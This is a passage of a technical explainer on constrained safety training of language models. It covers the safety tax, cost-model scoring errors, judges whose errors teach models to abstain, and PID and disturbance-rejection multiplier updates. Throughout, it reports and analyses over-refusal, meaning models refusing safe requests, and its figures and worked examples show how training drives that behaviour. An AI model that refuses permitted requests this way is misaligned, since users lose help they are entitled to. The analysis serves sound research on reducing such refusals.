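### Comparing four models

To find out whether the constraint caused a loss, a developer can compare four models:

| Model | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The competence there was to lose |
| Unconstrained fine-tuning of equal length | Damage from fine-tuning itself |
| Fine-tuning with a fixed penalty on cost | Damage from penalizing cost |
| Constrained training | Damage from adjusting the multiplier during the run |

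The three trained models should share the same starting weights, prompts, number of updates, learning rate and KL weight.

The unconstrained model is essential because fine-tuning can do great damage even without a harm constraint. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised training on specialized tasks lowered general ability by 33.2 percentage points on average. If those runs had included a safety constraint, a developer who had no unconstrained run for comparison might have blamed the constraint for the whole drop.

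Comparing a fixed penalty with a constraint is fair only at equal measured safety. Nobody can set the final level of safety exactly, so evaluators can train several models with different penalty weights and several with different thresholds, then plot competence against the rate of harmful answers. If the constrained models are less capable at the same rate of harm, the changing multiplier is the likely cause, because an exact optimizer would reach the same policy either way. If both groups fall equally far below the unconstrained model on tasks unrelated to harm, the cost model and the training prompts are more likely causes, since both groups share them.

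None of the studies in this section includes all four models. Xie and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal safety. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, on a safety dataset called R1-ACT, then repeated the training on a version of the data that s1.1-7B had rewritten in its own words. Both trained models responded safely 98.4% of the time on average, but the first scored 21.1% on reasoning tests and the second 42.3%. The starting model scored 57.8%, so more than half of the first model's loss was unnecessary for that level of safety.

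A constraint can also come out ahead in such comparisons. In a driving experiment discussed later, constrained training stayed closer to its starting policy.

### How large the published losses are

Researchers call the loss of ability from safety training the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop in average score on harmless reasoning tasks, or zero if the score rises.

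| Study | Starting model | Safety training | Ability score (%) | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Hu and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Supervised, DirectRefusal | 63.4 → 32.5 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| | | Supervised, SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Supervised, DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| | | Supervised, STAR-1 | 57.8 → 40.7 | 38.3 → 98.4 |
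| | | Supervised, R1-ACT | 57.8 → 21.1 | 38.3 → 98.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised, STAR-1 | 65.5 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 82.8 |
| | | Reinforcement learning, PPO | 65.5 → 62.1 | 44.0 → 83.5 |
| | | Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 65.5 → 61.8 | 44.0 → 78.7 |

The three studies used different tests, so only scores within the same study are comparable. Some of the tests are also small. The average in Huang, Hu and colleagues includes a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, on which DirectRefusal cut the model's score from 12 correct answers to 4. The study's training used only 1,000 safety examples, repeated five times. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on graduate-level science questions after training on SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers did not fall (29.5% before, 30.5% after).

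Huang, Hu and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with a reward for safe responses, and ability fell by only 0.9 to 3.8 points across three model sizes. It is too early to credit reinforcement learning for the small loss, because supervised training on STAR-1 lowered ability by 4 points in their tests and by 17 in those of Xie and colleagues. The starting model, the choice of tests and the training settings evidently matter a lot. None of these runs used a threshold with an adjustable multiplier, so the figures show how much safety training can reduce ability in general but don't isolate the effect of a constraint.

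Sun and colleagues also propose a method that removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning, and they describe it as effectively eliminating the tax. The 7B model's average score fell by only 0.7 points, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. When the scores were averaged, small gains on three other tests offset a little under half of that loss.

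They measured over-refusal on the same 7B model. In this table, false refusals are averaged over XSTest and two similar benchmarks, and safety over two sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | False refusals | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| R1-ACT | 49% | 79% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 48% | 99% |
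| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 22% | 96% |

SafeChain led to the fewest false refusals, but it made the model only slightly safer. R1-ACT led to more false refusals than STAR-1 and less safety, so the additional refusals brought no safety benefit. Training SAVeR² on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones cut its false refusals by more than half and lowered its safety by 3 points. That model still refused 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 39% of those in FalseReject, so its refusal rate depends heavily on the test.

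### When the benchmark or the judge changes the answer

Models that score equally on some safety tests can differ widely on another. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the models trained on the original STAR-1 and R1-ACT data both averaged 98.4% on three safety tests. On a fourth, BeaverTails, the STAR-1 model gave harmful answers 17.1% of the time and the R1-ACT model 40.0%.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in experiments that fine-tuned four small models on harmless data. After training on school mathematics, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than before on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. The results also depended on the judge, since for the smallest model the rate of harmful answers often fell during training according to one judge, while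 the rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose according to another.

Automated judges can also misclassify incompetent replies as harmful. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. If a cost model made the same error during constrained training, a loss of competence would raise the measured cost and could push the multiplier up further. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring *perplexity*, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. This helps to flag incoherent answers. For the four-model comparison, a developer should use at least two safety benchmarks and two judges, neither of them the cost model used in training.

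### Learning rate, batch size and the order of training

Poor optimizer settings can cause damage that looks like an unavoidable result of the training goal. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse of the safety tax, in which fine-tuning on harmless data makes a safe chatbot less safe. After ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama 2 7B complied with 16% of the harmful prompts in one test. With a better learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation setting (the number of batches combined into one update), it complied with under 5%. Its score on a conversation benchmark also rose, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. But on another test, its score for answering harmless prompts fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so part of the safety gain may have been over-refusal.

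This effect may be smaller for competence than for safety. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights, safety disappeared well before general ability did, so settings that eliminate refusals may barely affect algebra. A developer should still repeat the run with a lower learning rate, larger batches, and enough updates to reach the same level of safety before blaming a constraint. *HyperRepair* (2026), a paper on restoring forgotten abilities, cites earlier evidence that smaller learning rates also reduce the loss of ability.

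*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, a 2024 Meta study by Ung, Sun and colleagues, compared forgetting of safety tasks with forgetting of general tasks. They trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task followed by a general one, or the reverse, with equal amounts of data. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, avoiding social bias and responding gracefully to criticism. The model usually forgot the safety task more than the general one. In the worst case, accuracy on the bias test fell by 47 points after training on commonsense questions. When the general task came first, its accuracy fell by about one point or less in six of the nine pairings.

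In the other three pairings, scores fell by 7 to 17 points. In one of them, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 61% to 52%, which removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. General abilities therefore declined less on average, but some still fell noticeably. The model regained the lost safety skills almost completely after five steps of retraining, or with 5% of the original safety data, which suggests that it had mostly suppressed them.

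## Building the cost model, and how its errors become refusals

The four-model comparison can identify the cost model as the likely cause of a loss, but not which scores are wrong. To find the wrong scores, a developer needs to know how a cost model learns its scores and how an error in one score changes the policy.

### Ranking and classification in one loss

The cost model in Safe RLHF has two jobs. Its scores should rank responses by harm, so that training has a direction to move in, and the sign of each score should separate harmful responses from safe ones, so that the multiplier update has a limit to enforce. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses to each prompt and had crowdworkers compare them in pairs. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let the safety label $s$ be $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one. The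 loss for one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

The first term trains the model to rank responses, and it shrinks as the more harmful response's score rises further above the other's. It cannot set a boundary between harmful and safe, because adding 5 to every score would leave the differences unchanged. The other two terms set that boundary at zero by pushing the scores of harmful responses above it and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary, which only a harmful response should outscore.

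The ranking term pushes the scores of two responses apart even when both are safe. Crowdworkers will often judge a refusal to be more harmless than a useful answer on a delicate subject, so the refusal will tend to get the lower score.

The team tested each round's cost model on comparisons held out of its training:

| Accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two responses by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
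| Classifying a response as safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The classification error rose from about one in 23 responses to about one in seven. The researchers began attacking their own models in the second round, so harder prompts may explain the increase. The ranking error stayed near one in four pairs. Some of those pairs probably had no clear right answer, since the crowdworkers agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

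These accuracies leave out two things that matter for over-refusal. They don't separate safe responses scored as harmful from harmful responses scored as safe, although it is mainly the first kind of error that pushes a policy toward refusing. They also ignore the size of an error. A safe answer counts as correctly classified whether it scores −0.2 or −5, but constrained training treats those two scores very differently.

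### How the multiplier magnifies an error

The closed-form solution shows what a wrong score does. Suppose the cost model scores one response, $y_1$, too high by $e$ and gets every other response right. Putting $c(y_1)+e$ into the odds formula in place of $c(y_1)$ changes only one term:

$$\log\frac{\hat\pi_\lambda(y_1)}{\hat\pi_\lambda(y_2)}\;=\;\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_1)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2)}\;-\;\frac{\lambda e}{\beta}.$$

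Here $\hat\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy under the faulty scores and $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy under the correct ones, both at the same multiplier. If both responses have errors, $e$ is the difference between the two errors.

The error shifts the log-odds in proportion to the multiplier, so its effect on the odds grows exponentially. With a KL weight of 0.1 and the same cost-model error of 0.1 in each case, the odds of the mis-scored answer fall by a factor of 2.7 at a multiplier of 1, 148 at a multiplier of 5, and about 22,000 at a multiplier of 10.

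This result applies to the unnormalized objective $r-\lambda c$. Safe RLHF divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$ in its updates, which limits the growth but also has side effects.

The scale of the scores matters for the same reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by that constant. Two scorers can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, and a test of ranking accuracy would not detect the difference between the scorers.

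### One wrong score in the three-response example

In the three-response example, the harmful answer has a cost of 1, and the safe helpful answer and the refusal both have a cost of −1. Suppose the cost model scores the helpful answer −0.2 instead, with the threshold still at −0.9 and the KL weight still at 1.

| | Multiplier | Harmful answer | Safe helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
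| Correct scores | 1.85 | 5% | 83% | 12% |
| Wrong score, same multiplier | 1.85 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Wrong score, threshold met again | 4.8 | 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

In the second row, the helpful answer has become less attractive compared with both alternatives. The measured average cost is −0.31, which is above the threshold, so dual ascent raises the multiplier.

Removing every harmful answer would not be enough to bring the measured average cost down to the limit of −0.9. If a share $s$ of the responses are helpful answers and the rest are refusals, that average is $-0.2s-(1-s)=-1+0.8s$, which is at most −0.9 only if $s$ is at most 12.5%. The multiplier therefore rises until refusals have replaced most of the helpful answers, settling at about 4.8. At that value, the error of 0.8 has cut the odds of a helpful answer against a refusal from 6.7:1 to about 1:7.

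The policy in the last row gives a harmful answer about once in a thousand responses, roughly a fiftieth of the rate the threshold was meant to allow. Nearly all of the loss in helpfulness came from reducing a harm that existed only in the scores. With a looser threshold of 0, the same error raises refusals only from about 7% to 20%.

### Can ranking push a safe answer above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), who propose CS-RLHF in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, blame the ranking term for errors of this kind. If a prompt has $k$ responses, crowdworkers can make $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but give only $k$ safety labels, so six responses yield 15 comparisons and six labels. They argue that as $k$ grows, ranking could overwhelm classification and push a safe response's cost above zero just because the other responses are even safer.

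They support this with a worked example. Two responses are both safe, but crowdworkers consistently judge one of them more harmful. The safer response has a fixed score of −0.9. With five responses in total there are ten comparisons and five labels, and the example applies them all to this pair. The score $C$ of the other safe response then minimizes

$$-10\log\sigma(C+0.9)\;-\;5\log\sigma(-C).$$

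Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(C)\,(1+e^{C+0.9})=2$. At $C=0.1$ the left side is $0.525\times 3.72$, or about 1.95, so the solution lies just above 0.1. This positive cost puts a response that every crowdworker labeled safe on the harmful side of the boundary. With four responses, its cost would have stayed slightly below zero.

The example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which counts both labels in every pair. Each of the five responses appears in four pairs, so its label counts four times and it is compared four times. This one-to-one ratio holds for any number of responses. Replacing the 2 in the equation with a 1 gives a score of about −0.45, which is well below zero.

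The published loss rules out the fault under fairly mild conditions. The model must be able to set every score freely, and crowdworkers must never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. Suppose the highest-scoring safe response had a positive score. Each comparison with a safer response would push that score up with a gradient of at most one half, because the other response scores no higher. Each label term would push it down with a gradient of more than one half, so lowering the score would reduce the loss. A real network shares weights between responses, and real labels are inconsistent, so errors can still occur, but the number of comparisons doesn't cause them.

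Another calculation in the paper is wrong. It reports a loss of 12.2 for a cost model that already scores a safe response at −0.92 and a harmful one at 2.61. The calculation puts the safe response first in the ranking term, but the published loss puts the harmful one first. In the correct order, the loss is about 0.44.

Still, ranking can cause over-refusal even when the cost model classifies every response correctly. In the corrected example, one safe response scores −0.45 and the other −0.9. If the lower score belongs to a refusal, a multiplier of 2 and a KL weight of 0.1 cut the odds of the helpful answer by a factor of about 8,000. Both responses are on the safe side of the boundary, but the policy still gains from moving to the one with the lower score. Rectifying the cost would set both scores to zero and remove this incentive.

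### Sensitive words, and a classifier without rankings

Pandit and colleagues also report that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to sensitive words instead of meaning. A novelist who asked how a character could pick a lock was told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this reply 0.80, which counts as harmful. Another user asked how to get sensitive information out of government databases. The reply was a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical", and it scored 0.70. Human reviewers labeled both replies safe. A list of ways to kill time at an airport scored 0.59.

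These errors don't all favor refusals. The second reply was a refusal, and a polite refusal to suggest a good place for a murder scored 0.985, much higher than the airport tips. Errors that raise the scores of refusals and helpful answers by the same amount cancel in the odds, as in the earlier cooking example, but they also raise the multiplier, which magnifies any remaining differences.

The replacement is a plain classifier. Pandit and colleagues added a new output layer to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then trained that layer and the model's last six layers on 2,500 prompt-response pairs that humans had labeled safe or unsafe. The score is the predicted probability that a response is unsafe. Training never compares two responses, so there is no ranking term to push the scores of safe responses apart.

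XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that look dangerous. When both cost models scored the Safe RLHF policy's responses to these prompts, the original model classified only 18 correctly, while the classifier got 225 right. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the original model flagged 422 of 466 safe responses as harmful, while a version of the classifier trained on the Safe RLHF data flagged only 22.

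The results for the original model are hard to accept as they stand, because they imply an accuracy of 58% on the Safe RLHF data, while Dai and colleagues measured 84% to 96% on theirs. A difference in setup, such as the input format or cutoff, could account for much of the gap. The classifier's reported accuracy of 98% comes from 48 test items. The team wrote most of its data itself and judged many of the results, so the tests may favor the team's idea of what is safe.

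The strict labeling rule counts a response as unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. One prompt asked how citizens in a dystopian novel might smuggle information past surveillance. The reply suggested secret codes, hidden messages in art and meeting in person. The reviewers labeled it unsafe, and the classifier scored it 0.994. A policy trained against such scores would learn to refuse many ordinary requests for help with fiction, history and security. The classifier may make fewer keyword errors and still cause more refusals, because the labels mark this kind of help as unsafe.

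An experiment that changed only the cost model gives a better idea of how that model affects a policy. Both policies below were trained with Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier, and human reviewers judged their responses. JailbreakBench is a public set of harmful requests.

| Cost model | Team's own prompts: safe | Safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
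| Classifier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |

The classifier improved every figure, but the share of responses that were safe but unhelpful rose from 4.8% to 9.7% on the team's own prompts. On JailbreakBench, that share fell from 10% to 6.5%. Both sets of prompts mostly test resistance to misuse, so neither result shows how the policies would respond to a tax question. The full CS-RLHF method scored much higher, but it also replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

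Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, and it improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. This may be because a classifier can become so confident that it gives almost the same score to a mildly bad response and a terrible one, which would give training little signal for distinguishing them. The two papers used different classifiers and data, so comparing their results doesn't show which design is better.

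Fixing a known bias in a scorer can create a new problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and added a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

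They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably detect this. A successful fix, a bias that has moved elsewhere and an overcorrection can all produce the same results, including the same ranking accuracy. They recommend optimizing against the corrected scorer and examining the resulting responses. For a cost model, a developer could train a policy briefly, or sample many responses to each prompt and keep the one with the best combined score, then check whether refusals have increased.

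### When a judge's errors become a rule

Errors that follow a pattern are especially dangerous, because a policy can learn the pattern. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this in 814 training runs. The runs trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". In many runs, another language model judged the answers. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

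A lenient judge accepted too many wrong answers, so the trained models rarely learned to abstain. The researchers then made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated at least 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely.

The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly before training. The strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on capitals that had not appeared in training. It answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had answered correctly before training, but for only 1% of the present-day capitals.

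The strict setting alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers rejected correct answers at random, so that the models abstained equally often overall, Llama lost only about half of the former-state capitals. To isolate the cause, they also built a grader from a more lenient judge's recorded verdicts and changed nothing but the verdicts on those 12 answers:

| Verdict on the 12 training answers | Known former-state capitals refused | All new questions refused |
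|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 5% | 8% |
| All rejected | 90% | 6% |

The overall refusal rate fell slightly even though the model stopped answering nearly all prompts in one category, so a developer who monitored only the average would have missed the problem. A majority vote among five judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

The trained models also refused more than their judges rejected. Llama refused to name 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. When a judge rejected most answers of one kind, the model learned to withhold nearly all of them. If a cost model scores most answers about poisons as harmful, the policy may likewise stop giving the few that the cost model scores correctly.

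Training mostly suppressed the lost answers rather than erasing them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the models trained by strict judges gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former states they had refused.

Errors spread across all subjects did a different kind of damage. For one set of questions, the official answer key was so narrow that it rejected more than a third of correct answers. Four of the six Qwen models trained on it answered "I don't know" to every question. Their abilities had also suffered, since when forced to answer they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

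These experiments involved no harm, cost model or multiplier, so they show a possible route to over-refusal but not how common it is in safety training. Yue and Vance also looked for the pattern in a task with harmless and harmful requests from ten categories. Neither of the two judges they tried concentrated its rejections of harmless answers in particular categories, so they could not use the task to test the effect and trained no models on it. The pattern may be more likely with a cost model that reacts to words, since words such as "poison" or "hacking" cluster by subject.

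### Signs of a faulty cost model during training

When a cost model penalizes safe answers, measured cost falls while refusals on safe prompts rise. In the three-response example, raising the multiplier lowered the measured cost from −0.31 to −0.90 and increased refusals from 34% to 88%. Someone watching only the cost and the threshold would think the run was going well.

There is little direct evidence of this pattern from real runs. The closest comes from Pandit and colleagues, who raised their fixed penalty to 30. Every response then scored as safe, but many also fell to low rewards, including responses that had been close to the boundary. But they plotted rewards, not refusals, and compared separate runs instead of following one over time.

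To catch the problem, a developer can log the refusal rate on a fixed set of safe prompts at every checkpoint, and have people or an independent judge estimate how often the model gives harmful answers. If harmful answers are far rarer than the threshold should allow but the multiplier is still rising, the cost model is probably penalizing something else. A rise in refusals alone is weaker evidence, because refusals learned on harmful prompts can spread to safe ones even when the cost model scores every answer correctly.

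Before training, the developer can run a check that takes less work: sample helpful answers and refusals to the same safe prompts from the reference policy, then score them all with the cost model. If refusals score lower by an average of $g$, the exact solution shifts the log-odds toward refusing by roughly $\lambda g/\beta$. With a gap of 0.2 and a KL weight of 0.1, the odds of a refusal over a helpful answer increase by a factor of about 55 at a multiplier of 2, and about 22,000 at a multiplier of 5.

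The developer should compute this gap separately for each subject, as Yue and Vance recommend for judges, because an average near zero can hide a large gap for chemistry or medicine. The developer should also repeat the check on responses from later checkpoints, because the cost model may make new errors as the policy's responses drift away from those the cost model was trained to score.

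## Setting the threshold and updating the multiplier

Even with a perfect cost model, constrained training can penalize cost too heavily. Because the multiplier accumulates violations, a policy that is already safe may keep training under a penalty that built up hundreds of updates earlier.

### The multiplier as a running total

Ignoring the floor at zero, dual ascent gives the following multiplier after $k$ updates:

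$$\lambda_k=\lambda_0+\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\big(J_C(\pi_i)-d\big).$$

Engineers call this an *integral controller*, because its output depends on the accumulated error. Suppose a robot is allowed a cost of up to 20 per attempt, the step size is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at zero. If the policy incurs a cost of 40 per attempt for fifty updates, each update adds 0.2 and the multiplier reaches 10. If the policy then becomes perfectly safe, with a cost of zero, each update subtracts 0.2, so the multiplier takes another fifty updates to return to zero.

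A stricter limit makes the multiplier fall more slowly. If cost cannot be negative, the multiplier can fall by at most $\alpha d$ per update. With a limit of 5, that is 0.05, so falling from 10 to zero takes at least 200 updates. With a limit of 1, it takes at least 1,000. If a developer sets all negative costs to zero and also requires an average cost of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because every update adds either a positive amount or nothing.

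The running total also peaks late, because it keeps growing until cost falls back to the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed this in a simulated four-legged robot whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

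These oscillations occur because both the policy and the multiplier respond slowly. If the policy were fully optimized after each multiplier update, dual ascent would be gradient descent on the convex dual function, and small enough steps would reach the right multiplier without overshooting. In practice, the policy moves only part of the way to its new optimum between multiplier updates. Cost stays high while the policy catches up, so the multiplier rises past the value needed to satisfy the constraint.

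### What the policy unlearns in the meantime

Many implementations divide the combined signal by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not cause huge parameter updates. Reward then has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At a multiplier of 10, reward has only about 9% of the weight. A robot arm that works near people may then learn to stay still, because any movement slightly raises the expected cost.

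If all the safe options have the same cost, a high multiplier doesn't harm the exact solution, as the three-response example showed. But when the helpful answer was wrongly scored at −0.2, refusals reached 88% at a multiplier of 4.8. If the multiplier overshoots to 10 and the policy has time to adapt, refusals rise to 99.8% and helpful answers fall to about 0.2%.

In theory this is reversible, because the exact solution depends only on the current multiplier. In practice, a policy learns from the responses it samples, so a response that has become rare gets little reinforcement. At a probability of 0.2%, about three out of four batches of 128 responses would contain no helpful answer. The KL penalty favors restoring the answer, but its expected effect on the answer's probability also shrinks as the answer becomes rarer.

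Recovery can be harder still if the multiplier comes down late in training. The first round of Safe RLHF gradually reduced the policy's learning rate, as is common, and this leaves only small updates for relearning late in a run. The weights may also have drifted by then. Luo and colleagues found that forgetting continued after outputs had settled, so a long period of suppression could turn into a real loss of ability.

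This argument follows from the update rules, but direct evidence for it is lacking. The simulated robots in the studies below learned from scratch, so they had no pretrained competence to lose or regain.

### Thresholds that are out of reach

If no policy can meet the threshold, the multiplier never stops growing. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the safest policy has a cost of 22. With a step size of 0.01, every update adds at least 0.02 to the multiplier, so after 10,000 updates it is at least 200 and reward has less than 0.5% of the weight. Training then minimizes cost almost exclusively, but the policy still exceeds the threshold.

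Errors in the cost model can make a threshold unreachable. One version of Pandit and colleagues' safety classifier flagged about 5% of safe responses. If the constraint allowed only 1% of responses to be flagged, a model that gave only safe responses of that kind would still violate it. The multiplier would rise until the model switched to responses that the classifier flagged less often, which might well be refusals.

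The threshold can also be stricter than the safety labels. Dai and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and −3 in the next two. A response with a cost below zero already counts as safe, so with a threshold of −3, the multiplier keeps rising when the average cost is −2, even if every response is safe. The stricter threshold allows fewer harmful responses, but it also adds to the pressure toward refusals that have a lower cost than helpful answers.

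### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Waiting for a sum to build up and drain away is a familiar problem in engineering, and the usual remedy is a *PID controller*, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. At each update, their method computes three quantities from the latest cost:

$$\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d,$$

$$I_k=\max\{0,\;I_{k-1}+\Delta_k\},$$

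$$\partial_k=\max\{0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\}.$$

The multiplier is then their weighted sum, with a floor at zero:

$$\lambda_k=\max\{0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\}.$$

The proportional term, $K_P\Delta_k$, depends only on the current violation. It turns negative as soon as cost drops below the limit, so it lowers the penalty immediately. The integral term, $K_I I_k$, is the old running total, and $K_I$ is the old step size. Without this term, a small but persistent violation would never build up enough of a penalty. The derivative term, $K_D\,\partial_k$, adds a penalty when cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit. It is zero when cost is falling, so it doesn't slow improvement.

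Suppose the earlier example also had a proportional term with a weight of 0.25, but no derivative term. After fifty updates at a cost of 40, the multiplier would be 15, with 10 from the integral term and 5 from the proportional term. When the cost drops to zero, the proportional term becomes −5 and the multiplier falls to 4.8 in one update. It then reaches zero 25 updates after the drop, instead of fifty. In a real run, the higher early penalty would probably also have ended the violation sooner.

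Even with PID control, the integral term never falls if the threshold is zero and the cost cannot be negative. If the threshold cannot be met, the integral grows without bound.

Stooke and colleagues found that a larger step size could also remove the oscillations, but it lowered reward. On one task with the four-legged robot, a step size of 0.1 made the penalty swing between its extremes. With a step size of 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the robot could keep improving at its task on every update. This is encouraging for pretrained competence because a steady penalty avoids the phases in which reward hardly counts.

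Later results were mixed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared safe reinforcement learning methods on many simulated robot tasks. PID control was strongly unsafe for less of its training than the ordinary Lagrangian method. But PID control's reward was lower on 12 of the 20 navigation tasks in the main comparison and higher on 6.

The table gives reward as a share of what an unconstrained agent earned, and cost as a multiple of the limit:

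| Task | Ordinary Lagrangian: reward | Cost | PID: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives to a goal | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 2.47 |
| Car pushes a box | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Swimmer with a speed limit | 0.57 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

In the first task, the PID agent earned almost no reward and was still about as unsafe as the unconstrained agent, whose cost was 2.38 times the limit, so low reward does not always mean excess caution. In the second task, the PID agent stayed within the limit but earned far less reward than the ordinary method, which also stayed within it.

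### Controllers that estimate disturbances

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies the PID update using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The method aims to make the multiplier less sensitive to noise and to changes in the policy.

It begins with a loose limit and tightens it gradually. If cost starts at $J_0$ and is neither rising nor falling, the temporary limit after $t$ units of time is

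$$\rho(t)=d+(J_0-d)\,(1+c\,t)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $c$ sets the speed. With a starting cost of 40, a final limit of 20 and $c=0.1$, the temporary limit is about 34.7 at $t=10$ and 20.8 at $t=50$. This could suit a pretrained model that starts far from safe, because the multiplier does not build up a large sum before the policy has had time to respond. The price is that the model is allowed to be less safe early in training.

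The other change is an *observer*, a running estimate of the effect of everything other than the multiplier that changes the cost, such as sampling noise and shifts in the policy. The update uses this estimate to compensate for those effects. The multiplier is again a sum of proportional, integral and derivative terms, now measured against the temporary limit, plus a correction for that limit's curvature over time. The observer's strength links the three weights and is set from the costs seen so far, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

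Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated vehicles, using PPO and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit:

| Task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

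Disturbance rejection had the fewest violations on all five tasks, while PID was worse than the ordinary method on two of them. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 10 to 25 percentage points.

The team also argues that PID control is too sensitive to its settings. On CarPush, changing only the derivative weight moved the violation rate from 50.55% to 99.80%. But one of the new method's own settings mattered even more:

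| Value of the setting | PID: derivative weight | Disturbance rejection: proportional setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.55% | 86.08% |
| 0.1 | 66.00% | 16.25% |
| 0.01 | 67.28% | 42.83% |
| 0.001 | 99.80% | – |

At its worst setting, disturbance rejection had more violations than the ordinary method's 46.43% in the same test, so calculating the observer's strength automatically apparently does not remove the need for tuning. Some of these differences may be noise, since the ordinary method's rate on CarPush was 68% in the main comparison and 46% in this test.

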